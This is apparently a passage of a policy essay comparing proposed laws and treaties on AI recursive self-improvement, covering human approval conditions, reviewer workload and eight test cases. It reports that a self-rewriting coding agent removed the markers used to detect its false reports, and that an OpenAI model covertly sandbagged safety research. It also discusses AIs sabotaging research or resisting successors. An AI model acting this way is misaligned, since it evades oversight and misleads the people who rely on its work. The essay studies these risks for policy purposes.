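Neither American bill is close to becoming law. The Senate sent S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, and LegisLetter records no further action. The Sanders and Casar bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Some current employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. But President Donald Trump told the United Nations the day before the bill was introduced that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

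Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless it passes them first. The UK government has refused to support ControlAI's bill. More than ten MPs from several parties back the kill-switch amendment, which ControlAI believes could be the first law anywhere to define superintelligence if it passes.

Casar is already considering a narrower ban. In early November, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on social media. In an interview released on 11 November, he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it would be an important priority in the new Congress and might win some Republican support. Reason reports that when the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill. If Congress banned only the first precursor in that bill, it would not have to define superintelligence, but it would have to define what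 it means for an AI to "automate" research.

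## Human approval as the line between lawful and prohibited work

Three proposals would allow recursive self-improvement with permission instead of banning it outright: the Beijing statement, the UK bill, and a bill planned by Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat. They differ over who gives permission and what that person must review first.

### The three conditions

The Beijing red line rules out systems able to copy or improve themselves without "explicit human approval and assistance". IDAIS does not specify who the human must be, so it could be a company director, a customer or someone who has stolen the model. "Explicit" means that silence does not count as approval. "Assistance" means that a person has to help as well as agree, but the statement sets no minimum. An engineer who starts a training run that an AI designed and coded has in some sense assisted the AI.

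The red line concerns what a system can do, so written permission alone would not be enough. The system must be unable to improve itself without human intervention. A developer could arrange this by keeping the model's weights on a computer the model cannot reach. An AI with free use of the training cluster would cross the red line even if its developer had approved every change.

The UK bill's condition is more detailed. Automated AI research is an offence under ControlAI's draft only if the AI acts with "material autonomy", and clause 6(3) requires two things for that:

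- the AI "determines or materially influences" the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research
- no "natural person" (a human being, as opposed to a company) specified or approved them before "each material stage of direction or design"

An AI that runs a thousand experiments exactly as an engineer designed them has no material autonomy. An AI that designed the experiments itself also has none, but only if a person approved the designs before it ran them. That person needs no qualifications, does not have to look at the code, data or results, and may be the most junior employee of the company doing the research.

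Ro Khanna's proposed Human Control Over AI Act would ban recursively self-improving models, and any model that independently rewrites its main goals or the controls that contain it or shut it down. The ban would stay in force until the government had safeguards in place and an agency had approved "the activity". *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill from a summary that Khanna gave CNBC in late September. Only the summary seems to be public, so the bill's wording may differ.

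That new agency would license the training and deployment of models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report directly to it. Khanna may have added the ban on self-improvement later. Semafor's short account of an earlier five-step plan mentions the agency, certification of new models and criminal penalties, but not the ban.

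The summary does not define "the activity." If it means a particular project, the agency would keep control over each one, but if it means self-improvement in general, a single decision could end the ban for every company. The licensing scheme suggests a middle reading, in which the agency decides on each model. The same condition also seems to apply to the whole ban, so the agency could in principle approve a model that changes its own shutdown controls. That would be odd in a bill about human control, and it may only reflect the summary's brief description of the ban.

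| | Beijing statement | UK bill | Khanna's bill, from the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Any person | Any person, including the company's own staff | A federal agency |
| What they approve | Copying, self-improvement, or creating a system of similar or greater ability | Objectives, agenda, designs or methods that the AI chose or influenced | "The activity" |
| How often | Not specified | Before each material stage | Not specified |
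| Must they understand it? | Not specified, but they must also help | No | Not specified, though auditors could advise the agency |

A thief who ran a stolen model could meet the UK condition by approving his own project. Khanna's condition would rule this out by requiring the agency's agreement.

### The words missing from clause 6(3)

The UK bill addresses human involvement that is only a formality. Clause 5 covers precursor skills such as hacking, which count only if an AI can exercise them "independently". Under clause 5(4), an AI can act independently even with a person involved if the person's part is "nominal or perfunctory", if the person only supplies resources, access or labour at the AI's direction, or if the person's part is otherwise too small to amount to "meaningful human direction or control" over the important steps. Having a person click "yes" before each attack would therefore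 not be enough to take a hacking system outside clause 5.

Clause 6(3) doesn't exclude perfunctory approval, and clause 5(4) applies only "for the purposes of this section", so on a literal reading a perfunctory approval of AI research still counts. A laboratory whose AI did all the work could comply by having an employee sign a form before each stage. The Anthropic agents that studied how weak models can supervise strong ones designed every experiment themselves, and nobody signed off each design. A British company running the same study could make it lawful by adding those signatures, without changing what the agents did.

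A prosecutor could argue that signing an unread page is not approval in any ordinary sense. The defence would have a good answer, because courts usually assume that drafters who included a qualification in one clause but not the next omitted it on purpose.

The separate offence of recklessly facilitating superintelligence might cover some of these companies, since a manager who signs without reading has arguably failed to give the risk "due consideration". But the prosecutor would first have to prove a substantial risk, because the bill does not presume one from progress in AI research alone.

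The drafters could close the gap by copying clause 5(4) into clause 6. The bill might then forbid work like the quarter of Anthropic's research and development that Claude led in August. People supervised that work, but it is doubtful that they had meaningful human control over the important steps, because Claude chose many of them. Under the current wording of clause 6, a company doing the same work in Britain would mainly need to collect more signatures.

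### A reviewer with 400 proposals

If a laboratory's agents proposed 400 experiments a day and a single reviewer had to approve each one during an eight-hour shift, the reviewer would have 72 seconds per proposal, with no breaks. The reviewer could read a short summary in that time, but checking the code or finding out whether a similar experiment went wrong last month would take much longer.

If a proper check takes 20 minutes, one person can do 24 a day and the laboratory needs 17 reviewers. A large AI company could easily afford that, but it can add agents much faster than it can train staff. At 4,000 proposals a day, it would need 167 reviewers, or one who spent about seven seconds on each proposal.

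The reviewer could instead pick 24 of the 400 proposals at random and check those thoroughly. If eight of the 400 were dangerous, the sample would include at least one of them about 39% of the time. If the agents kept producing dangerous proposals at that rate, the reviewer would find one within a five-day week about 92% of the time.

Reviewing a sample of the proposals is better than glancing at all of them when the danger is too subtle for anyone to spot quickly. But a sample of 24 covers 6% of the 400 proposals, so a 72-second look at each one will stop more bad experiments if the reviewer can spot more than 6% of the bad ones in that time. Clause 6(3) would not permit sampling if each experiment were a material stage, because the other 376 experiments would go ahead without anyone's approval.

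The company could more easily put all 400 experiments into one plan and have a director approve it in an afternoon, because the bill does not define a "material stage". The director might understand the aims well but know almost nothing about the individual designs. A court might accept this if the experiments were small variations on one idea, but it should be less willing to do so if the agents could change direction along the way.

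A legislature could limit how many approvals one person gives in a day. A hypothetical clause might read, *No person may approve more than 24 stages of AI research in a working day.* Inspectors could enforce this limit just by counting signatures. Companies would respond by making each stage bigger, so the law would also need to limit the size of each stage. It could measure size by computing power and require separate approval for any experiment above a stated amount, but many useful discoveries about algorithms take very little computing and could fall below that threshold.

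### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

More time helps only if people use it to look for mistakes. Experiments in other fields suggest that people tend to look for them less when they work with a reliable machine.

In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. Those students noticed 59% of the events that the aid failed to report. Students with no aid noticed 97% of the same events, although both groups had the same instruments.

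Wrong AI suggestions can mislead professionals too. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong.

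A 2024 experiment with language models is closer to AI research. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers and computer programs were correct, then trained the model further using human approval as the reward. The model became no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a text and 18 points on programs. Even three minutes is two and a half times as long as 72 seconds. A company that rewarded its agents when a reviewer approved their experiments might similarly train them to be persuasive.

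None of these people were AI researchers approving experiments in their own field, and a specialist who could run a quick test of her own should do better. In a follow-up study in 2000, Skitka's group also found that people made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions. A reviewer who could go to prison would presumably pay attention, though that attention might fade after many proposals in one day.

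A more awkward problem is that trusting the models may be sensible. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions suggests that models can already correct some of their users' mistakes. As models improve, a reviewer who accepts their proposals will be right more often than one who overrules them. The reviewer therefore has good reason to get into the habit of approving, and is then less likely to notice the rare proposal they should refuse.

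### In defence of approval

Despite these weaknesses, an approval condition can separate ordinary tools from autonomous research without anyone having to measure how much of the work the AI did. An engineer who tells a coding assistant to write a data-loading program and describes how it should work has specified both the objective and the method. The same is true when an engineer chooses a range of training settings and a simple search program tries the combinations. The rule in *A Narrow Path* is hard to apply to such cases because it depends on whether the AI's role was "major".

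Approval also identifies a person responsible for a decision, who may otherwise be hard to find when thousands of agents share a project. If a court decided that signing a form without reading it was not real approval, the employee who signed could face a life sentence under clause 22 of the UK bill. Khanna would punish employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, and those who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. Formal authorisation makes it easier to prove that an employee knew a system was unauthorised, because the employee can look up its status.

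Companies could make the wrong person responsible. A director could delegate approval to a junior employee who lacks the time to read the proposals and the standing to refuse them. Clause 22 also covers anyone partly responsible for the offence, so the director might still be liable, but the junior employee's name would be on every form. Requiring the approver to have authority to stop the project would reduce this risk.

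Requiring approval can also create useful records. If a company logs the time of each approval, an inspector can see whether a reviewer signed 400 proposals in ten minutes. The US monitoring bill would let NIST ask companies to estimate how much work AI did without human review, and these logs would help them do so. A signature alone should not count as review in that estimate, because companies could then report no unreviewed work by signing everything.

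Finally, real review slows research down. With 17 reviewers who spend 20 minutes on each proposal, the laboratory can start about 400 experiments a day, however many agents it has. Whether review imposes this limit depends on what each approval covers and whether reviewers actually read the proposals. The UK bill sets no strict rule on either.

### Improvement that people authorise

Even honest, careful approval may not address the main danger, which could be fast improvement that people have authorised. Anthropic's recent acceleration happened while people still directed the work, and a manager could have approved every step without reservation. None of the three conditions limits how fast approved work may go.

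This objection is stronger if, as Salib argued in May 2024, AI systems would fear their successors and so would not improve themselves unless told to. He uses "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would behave. The usual assumption is instead that a capable system would improve itself if it could, since greater ability helps with almost any goal.

In his example, an AI whose goal is to make paper clips builds a more capable AI to get more done, and directs it to collect steel. The new AI begins taking apart the hardware that the first AI runs on. When the first AI tries to interfere, the new one destroys it. The first AI had no way to be sure that a more capable system would share its goals.

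Copying the goal into the successor does not solve the problem. If each AI gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, the two will compete for resources. Training can also produce goals that the trainer did not intend. Salib cites an experiment in which an AI learned to collect keys and open chests in a setting with more chests than keys. When researchers moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were worthless, because it had learned to value keys for themselves. An AI that trained its own successor could not rule out a similar result.

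Salib expects a system to understand this risk before it can improve itself, and to be able to improve itself before it can make sure that a successor shares its goals. Most people can understand the risk, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. A system able to improve itself would therefore already know why it should wait. Salib predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

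The argument has limits that Salib partly accepts. Some improvements, such as faster hardware, put a system's goals at less risk, although he thinks a large increase in speed alone could change its priorities. The argument also does not apply to a system with no understanding of its own goals. He notes that people might build narrow systems like this and use them to improve AI, which he calls "a serious danger".

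The larger gap in the argument concerns people, whom Salib does not expect to hold back as AI systems might. He describes AI companies as caught in something like an arms race, in which each continues because it expects its rivals to. He warns that people could push AI past human ability themselves, including by running millions of human-level systems and letting them coordinate freely. Anthropic's tens of thousands of agents are well short of that number, but the company is deliberately moving in that direction.

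If Salib is right about both AI and people, an approval condition mostly guards against the less likely danger. It stops a system from improving itself without permission, which he thinks a capable system would avoid doing, but lets a company order the same improvement, which companies are already keen to do. If he is wrong about AI, the condition is more valuable, but a system willing to improve itself secretly would not wait for approval, so the developer would have to make approval technically necessary, as the Beijing wording implies.

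Salib thinks that systems opposed to building more capable AI might obstruct human researchers by adding bugs to their code or spoiling their data. A reviewer who approves a plan beforehand would not notice this, and clause 6(3) requires no check afterwards. The OpenAI model that covertly did worse work shows that such behaviour is possible, though it did so on safety research, whereas Salib's reasoning suggests it would happen on research that makes AI more capable.

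Khanna's approach best answers the objection about authorised improvement, because the agency could refuse a project simply for moving too fast. A company's own reviewer is unlikely to do that while a rival is catching up. But the agency would have to be willing to refuse, and its reviewers could be as overworked as anyone else's. Khanna says he based the bill on talks with safety groups including METR and MIRI, not on what AI executives asked for, but he would not run the agency.

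### A speed limit in place of permission

A proposed California law would directly limit the pace of AI self-improvement. State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers can devote to recursive self-improvement, which Focal News describes as AI systems building more capable successors. Companies would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter.

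According to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), the wider package includes a "temporary moratorium" on self-improving AI. A moratorium sounds stricter than a cap, but the term may refer to the waiting period or to another bill in the package.

Neither the waiting period nor the cap on computing power for self-improvement depends on how carefully a reviewer reads. If the wait were three months, each new model could not help train the next one until that time had passed, even if agents could do the training in a week. The cap is weaker than it looks because it limits only a share of computing power, so a company that doubled its total could also double the amount it used for self-improvement without exceeding the cap.

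Officials would still have to decide which computing counts, since one coding session can contribute to both the next model and other projects. Under the bill, developers would publish monthly reports on how much computing they use for safety work and for advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. Focal News reports that Becker expects the bill to cover the five fastest-moving laboratories, which he did not name, and that the cost of the evaluators is undecided.

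A waiting period could also make human approval more useful. Reviewers would have weeks to study a new model before it began proposing experiments for its successor, and could use what they learned to decide which of its proposals needed more than 72 seconds of review.

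## Eight cases tested against six wordings

The six proposals often treat the same piece of work differently. The table applies each of them to eight ways of developing AI, from ordinary programming to research that nobody supervises.

| Case | Beijing statement | *A Narrow Path* | UK bill | Draft treaty | Sanders–Casar definition | Khanna summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A coding assistant writes training code that an engineer reviews | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |
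| 2. A conventional program searches overnight for better model settings | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 3. A model writes or grades its successor's training data | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed | Unclear |
| 4. Agents plan and run experiments under an agenda that a person approves weekly | Unclear | Forbidden | Unclear | Forbidden | Allowed | Unclear |
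| 5. Agents do the same without approval | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 6. An AI finds a faster way to multiply matrices | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 7. A deployed agent rewrites its instructions and memory, but not its weights | Forbidden | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed | Unclear | Unclear |
| 8. Automated safety research also makes models more capable | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Unclear | Allowed | Unclear |

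The verdicts assume that every text is in force as worded, that British ministers have made the regulations the UK bill needs, and that Khanna's agency has approved nothing. In cases 4 and 5, the agents' successful changes go into the company's next model. Case 8 follows Anthropic's study of weak models supervising strong ones. People choose the problem and decide what to do with the results, but agents design the experiments without human sign-off.

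The UK column covers only the offence of automated research, and the treaty column omits the cap on large training runs. Verdicts in the Beijing column depend on what the system can do with the access it has in each case. If they depended on what the model could do with any access, every case that used the same model would get the same verdict, including one where the model only corrects a spelling mistake.

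The Sanders and Casar column applies their summary's definition of superintelligence, which describes a system rather than a kind of work. That definition allows nearly everything as long as the AI falls short of people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and Epoch AI's tests suggest that current models still do. The bill's separate ban on precursors would change many of these verdicts. It could make a company's main model illegal even if the company used it only for the reviewed coding in case 1.

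### Code, settings and training data

In case 1, an engineer describes a change to the training program. The assistant reads the existing code, edits it and runs tests, and the engineer accepts or rejects the edit. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, though the company does not publish how closely engineers read each change.

*A Narrow Path* forbids using an AI assistant to write most of a training program. It limits what an AI may contribute, with no exception for work that a person reviews, and writing most of the program is a major role even if a single edit would not be.

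ControlAI's draft UK bill allows the same work because a person approves it, but the approval must come "in advance of each material stage of direction or design". On a strict reading, an engineer who reviews finished code approves it too late, because the assistant has already chosen the design. But nobody can approve a design that does not exist yet, so a court would probably ask whether the approval came before the next stage, such as the training run.

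Khanna's summary does not define recursive self-improvement, so its effect on cases 1, 3, 4 and 8 is unclear. Case 1, for example, would be illegal without the agency's approval under Willison's definition, which covers any AI that helps train its successor, but lawful under Anthropic's, which requires full autonomy.

All six texts allow the overnight search in case 2. Li, Zheng and colleagues ran a very large search of this kind for *Predictable Scale* (2025), training about 3,700 language models to find how the best settings change with the size of the model and its training data.

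The Beijing statement allows the search for a rather fragile reason. It prohibits systems that can create new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities" without human approval and help, and a search program running overnight creates models far more capable than itself. The statement still allows the search because few people would call the program an AI system, and because a person set up the search and supplied the computers. The treaty allows the search because better settings rarely raise a model's abilities "significantly".

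The Chinese company DeepSeek documented an example of case 3 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek first trained an intermediate version of R1 to solve problems step by step. It had this version write many solutions, used another of its models to judge some of them, and kept about 600,000 that passed its checks. It then trained the original base model on these solutions and about 200,000 other examples. The intermediate version therefore wrote most of this stage's training data for the model that replaced it.

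It is debatable whether the intermediate version improved "itself". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is. He also quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine "could design even better machines", leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good was describing machines that build other machines, so a ban limited to systems that change themselves would not address the original worry.

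*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) avoids this problem by paraphrasing the scientists' red line as covering an AI that improves "itself or other" systems. That wording would cover DeepSeek's intermediate version more clearly than "creating", the word used in the Beijing statement. Either wording would still allow the work, because DeepSeek's staff approved it and ran the training.

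The UK bill lists this kind of work, but the offence also requires material autonomy, and DeepSeek's researchers designed the procedure that the model carried out. If a model also wrote the rules for grading the answers, and nobody approved them, it would be choosing part of the method, and the offence could then apply.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues restricts "improvements to methods" for training general-purpose AI, so a company that repeats a known method is not doing restricted research. DeepSeek's method was an important advance in January 2025, so it would probably have counted as restricted then.

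### Experiments with and without weekly approval

In case 4, agents receive an agenda, think of experiments, write and run the code, and use the results to decide what to try next. Laboratories already work much like this. According to *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026), an OpenAI employee said that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments under human direction. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, reports that in some projects AI systems propose and test their own ideas, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. The weekly interval in case 4 is hypothetical.

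If each round of experiments takes six hours and the next round depends on its results, the agents can complete 28 rounds in the week between approvals. By the end of that week, they may be testing ideas that nobody had thought of when it began.

Whether this violates the UK bill depends partly on the word "or" in "objectives, agenda, designs or methods". Unapproved influence over any one of the four is enough for material autonomy, so agents that choose the designs have it even if a person approves the agenda but not the designs.

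The company would reply that one week's work is a single "material stage", which is plausible only if the agents keep to the original idea. Nobody can therefore tell whether the work is prohibited until they check what the agents did, and the company cannot know on Monday whether it is about to break the law.

The Beijing statement has a similar problem. A person has explicitly approved the agenda, but perhaps not the specific changes the agents make to the next model.

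The weekly approval makes no difference under *A Narrow Path* or the treaty. *A Narrow Path* covers the project because the agents have a major role in improving AI. The treaty restricts it because they are looking for ways to make the next frontier model considerably better. The treaty's technical body could still allow the project under monitoring, and a project that produced only small gains might not satisfy the word "significantly" in the treaty's wording.

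Case 5 removes the weekly approval. The agents decide what to study and put their changes into the next model without a person checking, and that model does the next round of research. Five of the six texts forbid this. Khanna's ban would apply because the work is recursive self-improvement under almost any definition. The Sanders–Casar definition still allows it because no superintelligent system exists yet.

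No laboratory is known to develop a frontier model this way, but Yamada, Lange and colleagues built a small version for *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025). People gave the system a broad topic in machine learning, and it chose its own hypotheses, ran the experiments and wrote papers about them. The researchers picked three of the papers and submitted them to a workshop at a major AI conference, where one received scores high enough for acceptance. They withdrew it, as they had agreed with the organisers beforehand.

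That paper reported that a proposed training technique did not work. *A Narrow Path* would still forbid the study, because it covers research regardless of the result. The treaty would probably allow it, since a small study of a failed technique would not "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence. The Beijing statement would also allow it, because the system trained only small models, much less capable than the one doing the research. The statement's ban would apply once such a system could change a full-sized model without approval.

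### A faster way to multiply matrices

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The method taught in school needs 64 multiplications of single numbers to multiply two four-by-four matrices. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a method that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers. AlphaEvolve uses Google's Gemini models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the versions that score best.

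The 48-step method does little or nothing to speed up AI training in practice. It uses about 2% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method, but it needs extra additions and more movement of data. AI chips also have circuits designed to run the ordinary method extremely fast. The 48-step method was for complex numbers, whereas AI training uses real numbers. Google reported no gain in training speed from it.

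AlphaEvolve did speed up training in a different way. It found a better way to divide large multiplications into blocks, which a chip has to do to fit them in its memory. This made an important operation in Gemini's training 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%. At the rate of progress the treaty assumes, that saving equals about three days of progress.

The treaty allows both discoveries because neither would "dramatically reduce" the computing power needed. A mathematical method that halved the computing power needed for training would be harder to classify. The reduction would certainly be dramatic, but a lawyer could argue that this was a general method of arithmetic and not one of the "methods for training" that the treaty restricts.

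*A Narrow Path* might treat the two discoveries differently. The 48-step method is pure mathematics, so it is doubtful that the work was "research or development of improving AIs". The better choice of blocks was plainly meant to improve an AI's training, and an AI found it. An AI that discovered a general method while trying to speed up its successor's training would fall somewhere between the two, so the table marks this case as unclear.

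The UK bill does not count general mathematics as AI research. Choosing the blocks is closer to the activities it lists, which include work to "optimise or validate AI systems or their components", so a company that left the designs to an AI would need a person to approve them. The Beijing statement allows both the mathematics and the choice of blocks, because AlphaEvolve did not change itself or create a new AI system, and Google's engineers decided what to do with the results.

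### An agent that rewrites its own instructions

An agent can improve a great deal by editing the instructions and notes it reads before each task. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025), a coding agent repeatedly rewrote its own code, including its tools and its approach to problems. The share of real software faults it could fix in a standard test rose from 20% to 50%, with no change to the underlying model. This was a laboratory experiment, but agents that keep notes for themselves are common in ordinary products.

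The most natural reading of the Beijing statement forbids case 7. The statement refers to an AI "system", and the system a customer uses includes its instructions and memory as well as the model. An owner who switches on the memory feature has arguably approved the changes in general, but the statement also requires "assistance", and the owner provides none. The signatories probably did not mean to ban note-taking. Their concern with copies and new AI systems suggests they were thinking of models, so a legislature that adopted the wording should specify models.

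*A Narrow Path* forbids a language model to train itself by optimising its own parameters, which does not cover writing notes. The agent has a major role in its own improvement, since it makes all the changes, but recording that a customer prefers short emails is hardly "research or development". The experiment with the coding agent was research, so the ban would cover it.

Under the UK bill, instructions are arguably a component of an AI system, and nobody approves the agent's changes. But the bill covers the agent only if achieving its objective would make superintelligence significantly more likely, and better notes for an office assistant would not do that. A company that designed a coding agent to keep improving its own tools would have a weaker defence.

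The treaty allows case 7 because the agent uses no new training method. It is less clear whether the Sanders–Casar definition covers the agent, because that definition includes a system that "can easily be modified" to match people at a broad range of tasks. An agent that rewrites itself is very easy to modify, but the experiment showed a large gain only in programming, and nobody knows how large such gains would be in other fields.

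Khanna's ban could apply to the agent because it might count as recursively self-improving, or because it might change its own "core objectives, containment or shutdown controls" without permission, in the wording of *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). An agent that changes "be brief" to "be thorough" in its instructions has not changed a core objective, but one that deletes "ask before spending money" may have.

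More worryingly, the coding agent in some runs removed markers that the researchers had added to its records to detect false reports of tool use. It did this against its instructions, and its false reports then passed the check. Khanna's summary might not cover this, because the markers neither contained the agent nor shut it down. Adding "monitoring" to the list of controls would cover it.

### Whether to exempt safety research

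The texts disagree on Case 8 because safety and capability are hard to separate. The problem matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise models stronger than themselves, as the weak model did in Anthropic's study. But the score also measures how capable the strong model becomes. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model would get 80% if it were trained on correct answers. Closing 97% of that gap, as the agents did, would bring the strong model to 79.4%.

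*A Narrow Path* forbids this because the agents had the major role, and the UK bill forbids it because nobody approved their designs. The Beijing statement allows it because the agents worked on small models and people would decide whether to use the findings elsewhere. Whether the treaty allows it depends on how much more capable the method would make a frontier model. Anthropic's result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, so the treaty might have allowed that study.

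None of the six wordings exempts safety research, and the UK bill comes close to discouraging some of it. When a court decides whether a developer was reckless, it must consider any additional precautions, except those designed to "manage risks arising from, rather than to prevent" a superintelligent system. A company could therefore get no credit for work on controlling superintelligence. This exclusion fits ControlAI's view that nobody should build such a system, but it assumes that the ban will succeed everywhere.

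The best argument for an exemption is that safety research needs to keep up with capability research. The AI Security Institute warns that faster AI development could outpace people's ability to assess risks and test safeguards. Suppose AI doubles the speed of both safety and capability research. A ban on all automated research would halve both speeds, giving society more time but no more safety research for each advance in capability. If the ban exempted safety research, there would be twice as much safety research for each advance.

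Some of this research will be necessary even under a strict ban. Sanders and Casar would have their new agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems, such as the ability to resist being shut down. Somebody has to develop reliable ways to remove these capabilities, and AI might help.

Automating alignment research was the goal of a team that OpenAI has since disbanded, and it is a key focus of one of Anthropic's teams. Scher and colleagues are sceptical of such plans. They argue that early AI systems may not be able to solve the hardest problems, while systems capable enough to solve them would be more dangerous to build. The systems doing the research might also be misaligned, which would make their work hard to trust. This last concern is not just theoretical, since OpenAI found that one of its models had covertly done worse work on safety research.

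These are good reasons not to shorten a pause in the hope that AI will solve alignment quickly, but weaker reasons to stop an AI from testing models for deception or searching records for signs of sabotage, because people can check much of that work and AIs already in use are capable enough to do it.

The bigger difficulty is abuse. A company could describe almost any improvement to training as safety research, and its staff might believe it, because a model that follows instructions better is usually both safer and more useful. Another team in the company could also use a test for dangerous skills to train a model in those skills.

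An exemption would also give companies a lawful reason to build and run large numbers of research agents. The agents that study weak supervision could later search for a better network design, using the same tools and computers. An inspector would have to read the agents' records to tell which they were doing.

An exemption based on the company's purpose would therefore be too easy to exploit. It would work better to base it on what the AI does and where the results go, as in this invented clause: *An AI system may test, monitor or examine an AI model for dangerous behaviour, but nobody may use the results to train another model unless the regulator agrees.* Under this clause, the AI Security Institute could have agents design and run its tests. Anthropic could let agents study weak supervision only with the regulator's agreement, because those experiments involve training models.

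The clause could do harm by delaying repairs to a dangerous model. Claude Sonnet 5 helped fix unwanted behaviour in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and this work went beyond testing. Under the clause, Anthropic would have had to wait for permission or make those repairs by hand. The regulator could approve routine repairs quickly if the company showed that the model's scores on ability tests had barely changed, though a company can easily produce low scores by testing badly.

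The treaty's drafters could name safety testing as controlled research, instead of leaving scientists to wait for a decision. California's planned reports on how much computing power companies use for safety and for capabilities would help too. If a company's safety research suddenly used twice as much computing power after a ban on other automated research, an inspector would know to examine that safety research.

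### Where routine development ends

The unclear verdicts arise mostly because the texts do not specify when routine AI development becomes recursive self-improvement. A project to draw that line, supported by the Future of Life Institute, began in August 2026 with an initial grant of $875,000, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). The researchers plan to work with developers, evaluators and governments on risk thresholds and on what to do when a system reaches one. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on which signs should trigger closer monitoring or a pause.

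Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell routine development from true self-improvement and which "configurations" need stronger safeguards. Configurations are more useful to regulate than models, because Cases 4 and 5 could involve the same model, computers and experiments and differ only in the approval. A test of the model would then give identical results in both cases.

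The working definition from the Institute for Security and Technology requires improvements that make a system meaningfully more capable and then compound. The AI Security Institute reserves the term for research that needs no human intervention and calls anything short of that "AI R&D automation". The AI newsletter Turing Post bases its definition on what the AI improves. It counts systems that improve how people build models, but not agents that improve their own prompts, tools and memory.

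| Where the line falls | Case 4, weekly approval | Case 5, no approval | Case 7, agent edits itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Security and Technology: improvements that compound | Yes, if each new model speeds up the next round | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if the gains continue to build |
| AI Security Institute: no human intervention needed | No | Yes, if people do none of the remaining work either | No |
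| Turing Post: the AI improves how models are built | Yes | Yes | No |

The Institute for Security and Technology's wording matches the danger best, because a loop that compounds under human direction can still move too fast for people to follow. It also excludes much harmless work, such as building an agent that records a customer's preferences but never gets better at improving itself. But a regulator couldn't apply it to a single experiment, because they would have to compare at least two rounds and decide whether the first made the second faster. They would also need a way to measure "meaningfully", and METR's estimates for Anthropic show how uncertain such measures can be.

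The AI Security Institute's definition is much easier to apply, at least in principle, because an inspector can look for the point at which people stop taking part. But that point would come too late for anyone worried about the acceleration already happening. Turing Post's definition is also simple, but it would exclude the coding agent that removed the researchers' markers.

Anthropic restricted Claude Fable 5's help with frontier models, citing the ability of recent models to "accelerate their own development", as Willison quotes. A filter of this kind has to classify each request separately, so it may detect a question about training a large language model but cannot easily determine whether the answer will be used in a loop that has been running for months.

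The Institute for Security and Technology expects self-improvement to emerge gradually, through combined progress in models, tools and the software that coordinates agents. A law based on that view could require companies to report important configuration changes before making them. A laboratory that planned to end its weekly approvals would have to tell the regulator first, even if it was not changing the model.
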